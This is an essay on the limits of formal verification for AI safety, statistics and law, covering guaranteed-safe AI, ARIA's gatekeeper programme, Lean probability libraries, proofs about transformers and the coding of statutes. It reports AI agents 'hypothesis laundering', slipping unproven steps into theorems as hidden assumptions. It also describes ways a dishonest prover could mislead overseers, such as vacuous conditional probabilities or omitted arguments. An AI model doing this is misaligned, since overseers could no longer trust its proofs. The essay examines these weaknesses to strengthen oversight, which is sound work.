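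A defender of the proposal replied that nobody needs to make the claim this objection attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving this requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no simulation of human bodies. The example answers Dickson for known pathogens, but not for harmful sequences missing from the list. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

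Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems, replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another participant doubted that the laws help much. They argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes, because scientists rely on measurements at every level between particles and ice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that perfect physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on facts about human cells.

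They also reply more broadly that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is a good reason to write such models even when they are too crude to support a strong guarantee. They further argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the system needs to predict only the results of its own plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

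### What can be specified

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. They suggest using AI to propose specifications and to find cases where two of them conflict. They also note that one can sometimes specify how a whole system should behave without specifying its parts. For example, one can require that a car not hit anyone even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like.

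Harm to other systems is hard to specify even in software. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay gave the example of a program that sends a series of innocent-looking requests to an online database and triggers an unknown bug. A specification that ruled this out would have to cover every system the program might affect, including those systems' undiscovered faults.

People are even harder to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, recommends the approach for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would write a model that covers everything a human mind might do, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. A model could allow every possible human reaction, but then hardly any useful conversation would be provably safe.

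Dickson's last objection is that even if a DNA synthesiser comes with a valid proof, a buyer can't easily tell whether the circuits inside are the ones the proof describes. A user of an online chatbot has even less evidence. The match between proof and machine is a physical version of the first premise, that the checker checked the right file, but comparator can't compare a proof with a machine, so someone has to inspect the hardware.

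### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

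The plan has changed. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). The programme has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explained to ARIA (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it would probably soon have many of the abilities the specialised models were meant to provide.

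Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving theorems much sooner than with modelling and specification, which so far seems to have been correct. AI systems now prove hard theorems cheaply, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the system to be modelled is mostly software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with a total of £22 million, to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work.

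Ammann hopes to move on to energy grids, transport and medical devices before the programme ends in late 2027. Some of these systems would have a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the world model, and a simpler backup controller. In the refrigerator, the monitor could detect that the temperature had risen by 2 °C in a minute, more than the model allows, and sound an alarm before the vaccines got too warm. For models of the climate or the economy, where even the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that the goal of verification may have to be consistency instead of correctness.

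## Proofs about probabilities and uncertain claims

When people can't be certain about something, as with the climate, they usually want to know how likely it is. Proof assistants can help with part of this, because probability is a branch of mathematics. But proving a statement about a probability is different from showing that a claim is probable. For example, it is a theorem that a fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads every time with probability 1/1,024, but no theorem can settle whether a particular coin is fair, because that depends on the physical coin.

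*Universal Radial Laws for Random Polynomials* (2026) comes with Lean proofs of several new theorems about polynomials whose coefficients are chosen at random. These theorems are as certain as any about whole numbers, because their hypotheses fix how the coefficients are chosen.

### One theorem, two diagnoses

Suppose a medical test gives a positive result for 90% of people who have a condition and for 5% of people who don't. If p is the share of people with the condition, then 0.9p of all those tested have it and test positive, while 0.05(1 − p) don't have it but test positive anyway. The probability that someone with a positive result has the condition is therefore

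0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, which Mathlib's *Conditional Probability* proves once for all events. Here are the results for 10,000 people:

| | 1% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| Of these, positive | 90 | 900 |
| People without it | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Of these, positive | 495 | 450 |
| Share of positives who have it | 90/585, about 15% | 900/1,350, about 67% |

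The same proof covers both columns, but a patient with a positive result is probably healthy in one and probably ill in the other. No kernel can check whether the value of p, the 90% or the 5% is right. These numbers are assumptions about the world, so they come under the fifth premise. Even with good data, p can be hard to choose, because it may be 1% among everyone invited for screening and 10% among people who went to a doctor with symptoms.

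Lean does at least force the prover to state the chosen prior, which is the distribution someone assumes before seeing the data. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes Mathlib's general version of this calculation, which takes a prior and a rule for how likely each result is in each case. Lean can't infer the prior, so it has to appear in the code, where an overseer can find it and ask where it came from.

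Mathlib's conventions can also mislead. Mathlib defines the probability of t given s as the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of s. If s has probability 0, the result is 0 for every t, even one that is certain to happen. A prover could therefore "prove" that an AI system has no chance of failing in certain circumstances by describing circumstances that never arise.

### Probability and statistics in Lean

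Mathlib has a lot of probability theory, including the strong law of large numbers (the average of many independent measurements approaches the true mean). According to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026), by October 2026 it also had the central limit theorem, which describes how such averages scatter around the mean. It has much less statistics. In a version from February 2026, Coretto found only one statistical component, a module on choosing between decisions under uncertainty.

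Other libraries are filling the gap. StatLib, a library for mathematical statistics, launched in June 2026, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. It puts definitions and statements before proofs, and Reservoir still listed it as version 0.1.0 in late November. StatLean covers more limit theorems but contains 44 axioms, most of them standard results that it does not yet prove. A third library, *StatsMLlib*, has 90 modules and no axioms or unfinished proofs, according to its Reservoir page. An overseer who receives a proof built on one of these libraries should therefore print the axioms that the proof depends on.

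Textbooks and Mathlib often define the same concept differently. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalises a probability textbook, proves that the book's definition of an integral agrees with Mathlib's more general one. Such proofs help readers who know only the textbook definition check what a formal statement means.

### What a statistical theorem assures about data

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how they will vote. If their answers are independent, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But if the 1,000 people are 250 families of four, and each family always votes alike, the pollster has only 250 independent answers, and the margin is about 6 points. The theorem behind the usual formula is still true, but it doesn't apply to this poll because it assumes that all 1,000 answers are independent. Lean can't detect from the numbers that this assumption is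 false.

Formalising a statistical theorem makes it easier to see what the theorem assumes about the data. Coretto formalised five classical results and traced 32 mathematical conditions to their sources. Of these, 22 are explicit in the sources and nine are implicit. The last concerns a step in a standard proof about estimates from large samples. The law of large numbers applies at a fixed value of a parameter, but the proof uses it at a value that depends on the data.

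An example shows why that matters. Let fₙ(x) be 1 if x = 1/n and 0 otherwise. For any fixed x, fₙ(x) is 0 for all but at most one n, so it approaches 0. But if x = 1/n for each n, then fₙ(x) is always 1. Statisticians have long known how to repair the step with a stronger law, and none of the theorems in Coretto's sources was false. But someone who read only "by the law of large numbers" couldn't tell which condition the step needed.

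A formal statement in statistics can also be trivially true. In an early version of another case, Coretto wanted to show that a method for finding the few variables that matter among many rarely fails. The Lean statement was that, for a given number of variables p, there is some constant c for which the chance of failure is at most c/p. With 1,000 variables, one can choose c = 1,000, which makes the bound 1, and no probability exceeds 1. The file compiled with the proof still missing, and it would have compiled with a proof too. Coretto fixed the problem by making c part of the hypotheses, so that nobody could choose it afterwards.

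AI agents can introduce a different weakness. When an agent can't prove a step, it may add that step to the theorem as an extra assumption, which won't appear in the list of axioms. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this "hypothesis laundering" in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. Their agents added four such assumptions to drafts of one theorem. Another agent, whose job was to trace every assumption to a page of the textbook, caught them.

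Some papers use Lean for only part of the argument. *Moment-Free Kunchenko Stochastic Polynomials via Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026) reasonably limits its Lean proofs to its algebraic identities and states that they do not cover its claims about large samples.

Formal proof is better suited to programs that generate their own randomness. Amazon uses SampCert, a Lean library for differential privacy, which protects individuals' data by adding random noise to published results. The probabilities in its theorems come from the program's random choices, so an overseer has to trust a random number generator but doesn't have to rely on a guess about how people behave.

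### When new facts change the conclusion

In a deductive argument, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Lean can prove this in one line:

`theorem extra {P Q R : Prop} (h : P → R) : P ∧ Q → R := fun x => h x.1`

If P implies R, then P and Q together also imply R, whatever Q is. The proof simply ignores Q.

New evidence, by contrast, can make a probable claim improbable. The patient from the 10% group had a 67% chance of having the condition after one positive result. A second test of the same kind then comes back negative. If the two tests err independently, the second will be negative for 90 of the 900 people with the condition who tested positive the first time, and for about 428 of the 450 without it. The patient's chance of having the condition is now 90/518, or about 17%.

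Both calculations are correct, and Lean would accept a proof of each. The 67% is still the right probability given only the first result, but the doctor now needs the one given both. So Lean can handle evidence that changes a conclusion if someone puts all the relevant evidence into the statement, but it can't check whether the doctor forgot the second test.

### How small doubts add up

A valid argument guarantees its conclusion only if all its premises are true. If we are slightly unsure of each premise, we can still limit how unsure we should be of the conclusion. Let ε₁, …, εₙ be the probabilities that each of n premises is false. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. So

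P(conclusion is true) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₙ)

This is the union bound, and it holds however the premises are related. For ten premises:

| Each premise is true with probability | Guaranteed for the conclusion | All ten true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | At least 90% | 90.4% |
| 95% | At least 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | At least 0% | 34.9% |

An argument with ten premises, each 95% likely, may therefore have a conclusion that is only 50% likely. Arguments about the world, including legal cases with disputed facts, easily have that many premises. The conclusion may still be much more likely than 50%, though the argument alone doesn't establish this, because the same mistake may make several premises false at once, or the conclusion may be true for some other reason.

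Doubts can accumulate over the steps of a prose proof too. If a proof has 10,000 steps and a reader is 99.99% sure of each, independently, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. With a Lean proof, nearly all the doubt is in the five premises, such as whether the checker is correct, and more steps add very little. That is why people can be confident in very long Lean proofs. This advantage disappears when the proof rests on ten doubtful facts about the world, because checking the steps more carefully doesn't make the facts more likely.

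### Compact proofs about neural networks

An AI model's accuracy is also a probability. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so one can try to prove that its accuracy is above some level instead of estimating it from tests. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network's task was to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

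Each proof has two parts. First, a mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation, given the weights of any network of this type, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The researchers then run the calculation on a particular network, and the result is a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy.

The simplest calculation tries all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but would be infeasible for a large model. To shorten the calculation, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks solve the problem. The networks give more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copy the number with the most weight.

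This makes a shorter proof possible. The networks combine the four numbers by a kind of weighted average. Certain simplified versions of an input keep its largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value. If a network is right on those versions, it must also be right on the input itself, so the calculation has to cover only the simplified inputs. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations miss.

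| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simplified inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Approximations as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for limiting errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees for the same networks. At a given length, the guarantee was stronger when the approximation was closer to the network's actual behavior, so understanding the network better helped.

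The main obstacle is that worst-case errors compound. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from −1 to 1. The total is always 0, but someone who studies the parts separately has to allow for −1 from each, and so can prove only that the total is at least −2. In one attempt, allowing for small errors in several parts in this way gave a bound on the total error that was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. The union bound is similarly pessimistic because it allows for the worst way the premises could be related.

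The networks had a single layer and lacked some standard components of language models. The proofs also assume that every input is equally likely, which is never true of what people ask a chatbot. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up papers, from 2024 and 2025. It treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of how a network works, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. This seems a more realistic use for now than certifying a large model. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

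### Heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, had already proposed a way to make such estimates. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove, such as that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes x and x + 2). A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². We should expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and infinitely many in all.

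There are four pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, which is somewhat lucky but no reason to doubt the method. A more serious problem would be if the presumption were wrong, as it could be. The same argument applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, and gives that conclusion a probability of 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3, and the estimate collapses once this is taken into account. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

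Proof is much harder. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra helped to prove, with a Lean formalisation, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. This improved the best proved bound, but it is still far from 2.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could judge heuristic arguments as a kernel judges proofs. Such a program, a heuristic estimator, would work differently from a proof checker:

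| | Proof checker | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A statement and one proof | A statement and any number of arguments |
| Output | Proved, disproved or no verdict | A probability |
| With no argument | No verdict | A default guess |
| When a new argument arrives | An earlier proof still stands | The probability may change completely |

They listed six properties that a good estimator should have and knew of no estimator with all six. For example, the probabilities it gives to all the possible outcomes should add up to 1. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. An estimator that always guesses the midpoint of the provably possible range would give each of the four combinations of A and B a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2.

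Even a perfect estimator wouldn't protect an overseer from misleading omissions as a kernel does. A dishonest prover can't make a valid proof misleading by leaving out other arguments, because the theorem is true regardless. But a prover could submit the independence argument for x and x + 1 without mentioning even numbers. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. So a heuristic argument isn't a certificate in the full sense, and an overseer would need somebody to look for the arguments the prover left out.

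The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is now trying to apply heuristic arguments to neural networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of using a model's weights to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, without having to see it happen. Testing can't provide this estimate because it easily misses rare failures, as it does in ordinary software.

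One of ARC's examples shows how its estimates differ from sampling. The question is what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 100 of them and 60 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60%. ARC's method starts by presuming that even and odd are equally likely and that one number's result reveals nothing about another's. The 100 results then count only for the numbers we checked, and the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. The presumption is a good one for this question. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the two kinds of number balance out nearly as well as fair coin tosses would.

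ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network with random weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. It calculates the mean, spread and further statistics of the signals in each layer from those in the layer before. But training gives a network structure that random weights don't have, so presumptions of independence may fail. ARC plans to record this structure as training adds it and supply it to the estimator as further arguments. It doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and it can't fully explain even very small trained networks. Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, calls this research "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc* and plans to spend the next six months mainly on it.

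## Proofs about law and everyday arguments

A statute is a little like a set of axioms, because it defines terms and states what follows when certain conditions hold. Since the 1950s, people have tried to translate parts of the law into logic. They have had the most success with taxes and benefits, where the law mostly describes a calculation. A proof can settle less when the conclusion depends on which cases an ordinary word covers.

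### A nationality law as a program

In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without a lawyer's help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. They used Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". Slightly simplified, the Act's first rule is that x is a British citizen if:

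- x was born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, and
- z is a parent of x, and
- z was a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom when x was born.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to its conditions and asks the user for any facts it can't derive, such as Peter's place of birth. It can then list the rules it applied, so the user can check the answer.

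Some of the Act's conditions, such as being of good character, are vague. Sergot and colleagues left these undefined and had the program assume that they hold and attach them to its answer. For example, it might report that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

Negative conditions caused more trouble. Prolog treats any claim it can't prove as false, which is reasonable for exceptions when the Act lists them all. But under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it would conclude that neither does and deny the baby citizenship, the opposite of what the provision is meant to do. Sergot and colleagues had to rewrite the condition so that it counts against the baby only when both parents are known.

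If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the baby's citizenship no longer follows. To allow for this, a Lean version would need an explicit premise that nobody has shown the contrary, and that premise may later become false. The Act doesn't specify what should happen to the child then, and its drafters seem not to have thought of the case.

### Rules with exceptions

Statutes often state a general rule first and its exceptions much later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language designed for this pattern. Its main example is Section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their main home pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the last five years. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. A couple who qualify and make a $400,000 profit owe no tax on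 it, but a program that left out the exception would tax $150,000 of it.

A definition in Catala has a general case and any number of exceptions. If no exception applies, the program uses the general case. If exactly one applies, the program uses that one. If several apply and none has priority, the program stops and reports a conflict.

Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate this with a small invented tax law. The rate is 20% of income, but 10% for households that earn at most $10,000, and 15% for households with three or more children:

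| Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | None | $20,000 |
| $9,000 | 1 | Low income | $900 |
| $60,000 | 3 | Large household | $9,000 |
| $9,000 | 3 | Both | Conflict |

The law doesn't specify how much the last household must pay. An ordinary program would probably hide this gap. The household would pay $900 if the programmer tested for low income first, or $1,350 if the test for children came first. Either way, the programmer would have decided a legal question, perhaps without noticing.

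One could also write this law in Lean by adding every exception to the conditions of the general rule, so that the rate is 20% if income is above $10,000 and there are fewer than three children. Each new exception would then require rewriting the general rule, and the code would soon stop resembling the statute. In Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work together and put each piece of code directly below the paragraph it translates.

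Catala is a programming language, not a proof assistant, but Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to prove that the most delicate step of its compiler preserves the meaning of the rules. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the statute, so people still have to check that by reading both. In a small trial, 18 law students with no programming experience read part of the code for Section 121, in which the researchers had planted an error by changing a ≤ to a ≥. Seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of the seven spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students, who were French, didn't know US tax law. Still, an overseer shouldn't put much weight on certification by someone with so little training.

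### Errors in official texts and software

Mistakes in this kind of software can be expensive. Goutagny and colleagues mention Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants and $2.2 billion in unplanned spending.

Merigoux and colleagues wrote the whole calculation of French family benefits in Catala and compared it with the state's online simulator. The results agreed on their test cases. But when the researchers read the simulator's source code, part of the OpenFisca project, they found that it applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, where the law makes an exception. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error.

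The rules for housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients in France, also had problems. *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022) reports that one official order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and that another lacked a table of figures. The government corrected both in July 2022. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) reports several ambiguities about dates. A deadline one month after 31 January, for instance, could fall on the last day of February or in the first days of March.

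The rules for housing benefits also conflict when someone shares a rented bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had found this conflict by hand. CUTECat, a tool that generates test cases to follow every path through a Catala program, found it again after producing 186,390 cases in under seven hours. The public administrations that Merigoux asked considered the situation unlikely and never said which rule should apply.

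None of this shows whether the French state pays the right amounts. The system that calculates the actual housing payments is written partly in COBOL, and the researchers found its published code unreadable. They therefore wrote their own version from the law instead of auditing the state's code.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked readers to imagine a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of clear cases and an uncertain edge, which he later called open texture. Logic can't settle the cases at the edge, because the dispute is about whether the word applies.

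Here is Hart's rule in Lean, applied to a bicycle:

```
theorem banned {Thing : Type} (Vehicle InPark Banned : Thing → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ x, Vehicle x → InPark x → Banned x)
    (bike : Thing) (v : Vehicle bike) (p : InPark bike) :
    Banned bike := rule bike v p
```

The proof is valid, but the hypothesis `v` assumes that a bicycle is a vehicle. Someone else could assume that it isn't and that the park bans only vehicles, then prove that the bicycle is allowed, and the kernel would accept that proof too.

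Even core cases can be open to doubt. Lon Fuller replied to Hart with the example of veterans who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule may not have been meant to exclude a monument.

Precedent doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a court rules that an electric scooter is a vehicle. We can add this decision to the formal rules, but we have to choose how general to make it. "Anything with a motor is a vehicle" and "anything that can exceed 20 km/h is a vehicle" both fit the decision, but only the first covers a slow motorised wheelchair. Sergot and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing an Act so new that it had no case law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points to a more ambitious model by the philosopher John Horty, which represents law as a ranking of reasons. A proof could then show that a new decision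 is consistent with the ranking, but somebody still has to judge which reasons are present in the new case.

The facts may also be in dispute. If two witnesses disagree about whether the scooter was in the park, a court has to weigh their evidence. A proof cannot remove any doubt that remains, so that doubt also applies to its conclusion.

For a benefits claim, the division looks like this:

| Question | Can a certificate settle it? |
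|---|---|
| Does this amount follow from these rules and these facts? | Yes |
| Can two of the coded rules conflict? | Yes, with an example of a conflict or a proof that covers every case |
| Do the coded rules match the statute? | No, someone has to read both |
| Does a phrase such as "living together" cover this household? | No, an official or a court has to decide |
| Are the stated facts true? | No, that takes evidence |

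The third and fourth questions belong to the fourth premise, that the statement is as intended. When a Lean statement of an Erdős problem is wrong, there is usually a definite claim that it should have expressed, but a legal rule may have no settled meaning until a court chooses one. Some philosophers, notably Ronald Dworkin, have argued that even hard cases have a right answer. Even if they are right, lawyers still have to find that answer by arguing about purposes and principles, and those arguments are at least as hard to formalise as the rule.

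### Checking a model's reasoning

AI models now answer many legal and medical questions, and researchers have tried to check the reasoning behind the answers. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, most of them at Amazon Web Services, built a system that checks a chain of thought one step at a time. In one of their examples, a benefit is available to anyone under 21 who lives with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his father Bob, qualifies in 2023. For each step of the model's answer, VeriCoT does the following:

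1. A language model translates the step into logic. "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" becomes a formula about his age.
2. A solver called Z3 checks whether the formula follows from what the system has already accepted, or contradicts it.
3. If it does neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. Here it supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth.
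4. The solver checks whether the step now follows. If it still doesn't, the system marks the step as ungrounded.

A step can also fail because the language model can't translate it. Like GPT-5 in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, VeriCoT may add common knowledge as a premise, but it lists these additions so that a reader can reject them.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The last column follows from their published figures:

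| Questions | Arguments that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| US tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On the puzzles, passing the check was a strong sign that the answer was right. On tax law, about 85% of the arguments failed the check, though most of those had reached the right answer. The most common failure was an ungrounded step, one for which the system found no sufficient premises, so the 85% should not be read as the share of arguments that logic can't express.

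When the researchers showed the model its failed steps and asked it to revise them, the pass rate on tax law rose from 15.2% to 25.2%, while the share of right answers rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. The number of steps that failed in translation hardly changed. So the revisions mostly gave the model better-supported arguments for answers it already had. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system can mistranslate a step or accept an unfounded premise. A second model judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises for tax law acceptable.

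### Checking answers against a policy

A company's own policies are easier to formalize than the law in general, because the company can say what they mean. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the method behind Amazon's automated reasoning checks and attributes it to Bayless and colleagues. A language model turns a policy document into formal rules and stores each rule with a version in ordinary language. A solver can then use the formal rules, and people who don't read logic can review the ordinary-language versions, though their review is useful only if the two versions agree.

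Amazon researchers address that problem in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026). Often we don't need a formula that captures a sentence exactly. Suppose a policy says that customer data must be "adequately protected". If everyone agrees that encrypted data on a locked server is adequately protected, then a formula requiring encryption and a locked server is sufficient, and a proof that a system satisfies it shows that the system meets the policy. A formula that requires only a password may be necessary but not sufficient, in which case a system that violates it breaks the policy, but one that satisfies it may break the policy too. This is a good way to handle vague words, because it leaves borderline cases undecided. But a language model judges whether the formula is sufficient or necessary for the sentence, so the certificate depends on that model's reading.

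*Closing the Loop* reports that researchers outside law have achieved 99% soundness by checking several translations of the same text against each other. A system this sound rarely approves something it shouldn't, but soundness doesn't measure how often the system gives a useful answer, since one that approved nothing would be perfectly sound.

Translating traffic rules into formal logic depends heavily on the available vocabulary. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates written requirements into a logic for events over time. The researchers first removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets. On real driving law, the main obstacle was a gap between the law's terms and the basic statements from which the system builds its formulas.

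Little work on law has been done in Lean itself so far. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes using Lean to check that AI agents in finance follow the rules. It relies on Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which revises its proofs until Lean accepts them, and argues that this effectively removes the risk of "hallucinated compliance". That claim is too strong, because Lean can't detect an error made in translating a policy into a formal statement. If a policy requires approval for trades above $1 million and the translator writes $10 million, Lean will accept a proof that a $5 million trade needs no approval. *Law And Order* (2026) gives the same warning about programs that encode tax law.

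*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a way to avoid translation. In natural logic, a program reasons about the sentence itself by replacing words. From "a dog is in the park" it can infer "an animal is in the park", because every dog is an animal. The verdict follows mechanically from the replacements, so the displayed steps are the ones that produce it. But the method doesn't settle Hart's question of whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, so it can't settle whether one may replace "bicycle" with "vehicle".

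### Whether explicit premises are enough

Even with these limits, one could argue that the main benefit of formalising an argument is that it brings the premises into the open, rather than that it produces a proof. People can then debate the premises even if they never agree on the conclusion. Sergot and colleagues similarly think that many of the advantages of putting legislation into logic don't depend on using a computer, because the work itself exposes ambiguity.

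The French experience supports them. Researchers found the missing overseas exception by reading code, and Merigoux found the roommate conflict while writing the rules out. Both discoveries required only stating the law precisely enough for a computer to run it, not proving a theorem.

An explicit premise is useful only if someone reads it critically, though, and five of the seven students who certified the Section 121 code missed the error in it. The deciding premise can also look like a harmless definition, such as "a bicycle is a vehicle." And precise code may settle questions that the law left open. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of the housing benefits, lists imprecision and simplification among the unnoticed choices programmers make when they translate law into code. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani also learned from officials that when the agency that pays the benefits says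 it can't implement a rule in its software, the ministry rewrites the rule.

The reply still seems right that the benefit lies mainly in exposing premises, but this means a kernel adds little to many everyday arguments. The proof of `banned` is one short line that a cyclist contesting the fine won't dispute, so a plain list of premises would be just as useful. Machine checking is worth more when the deduction is long, as with housing benefits, where nobody could work through 186,390 cases by hand.
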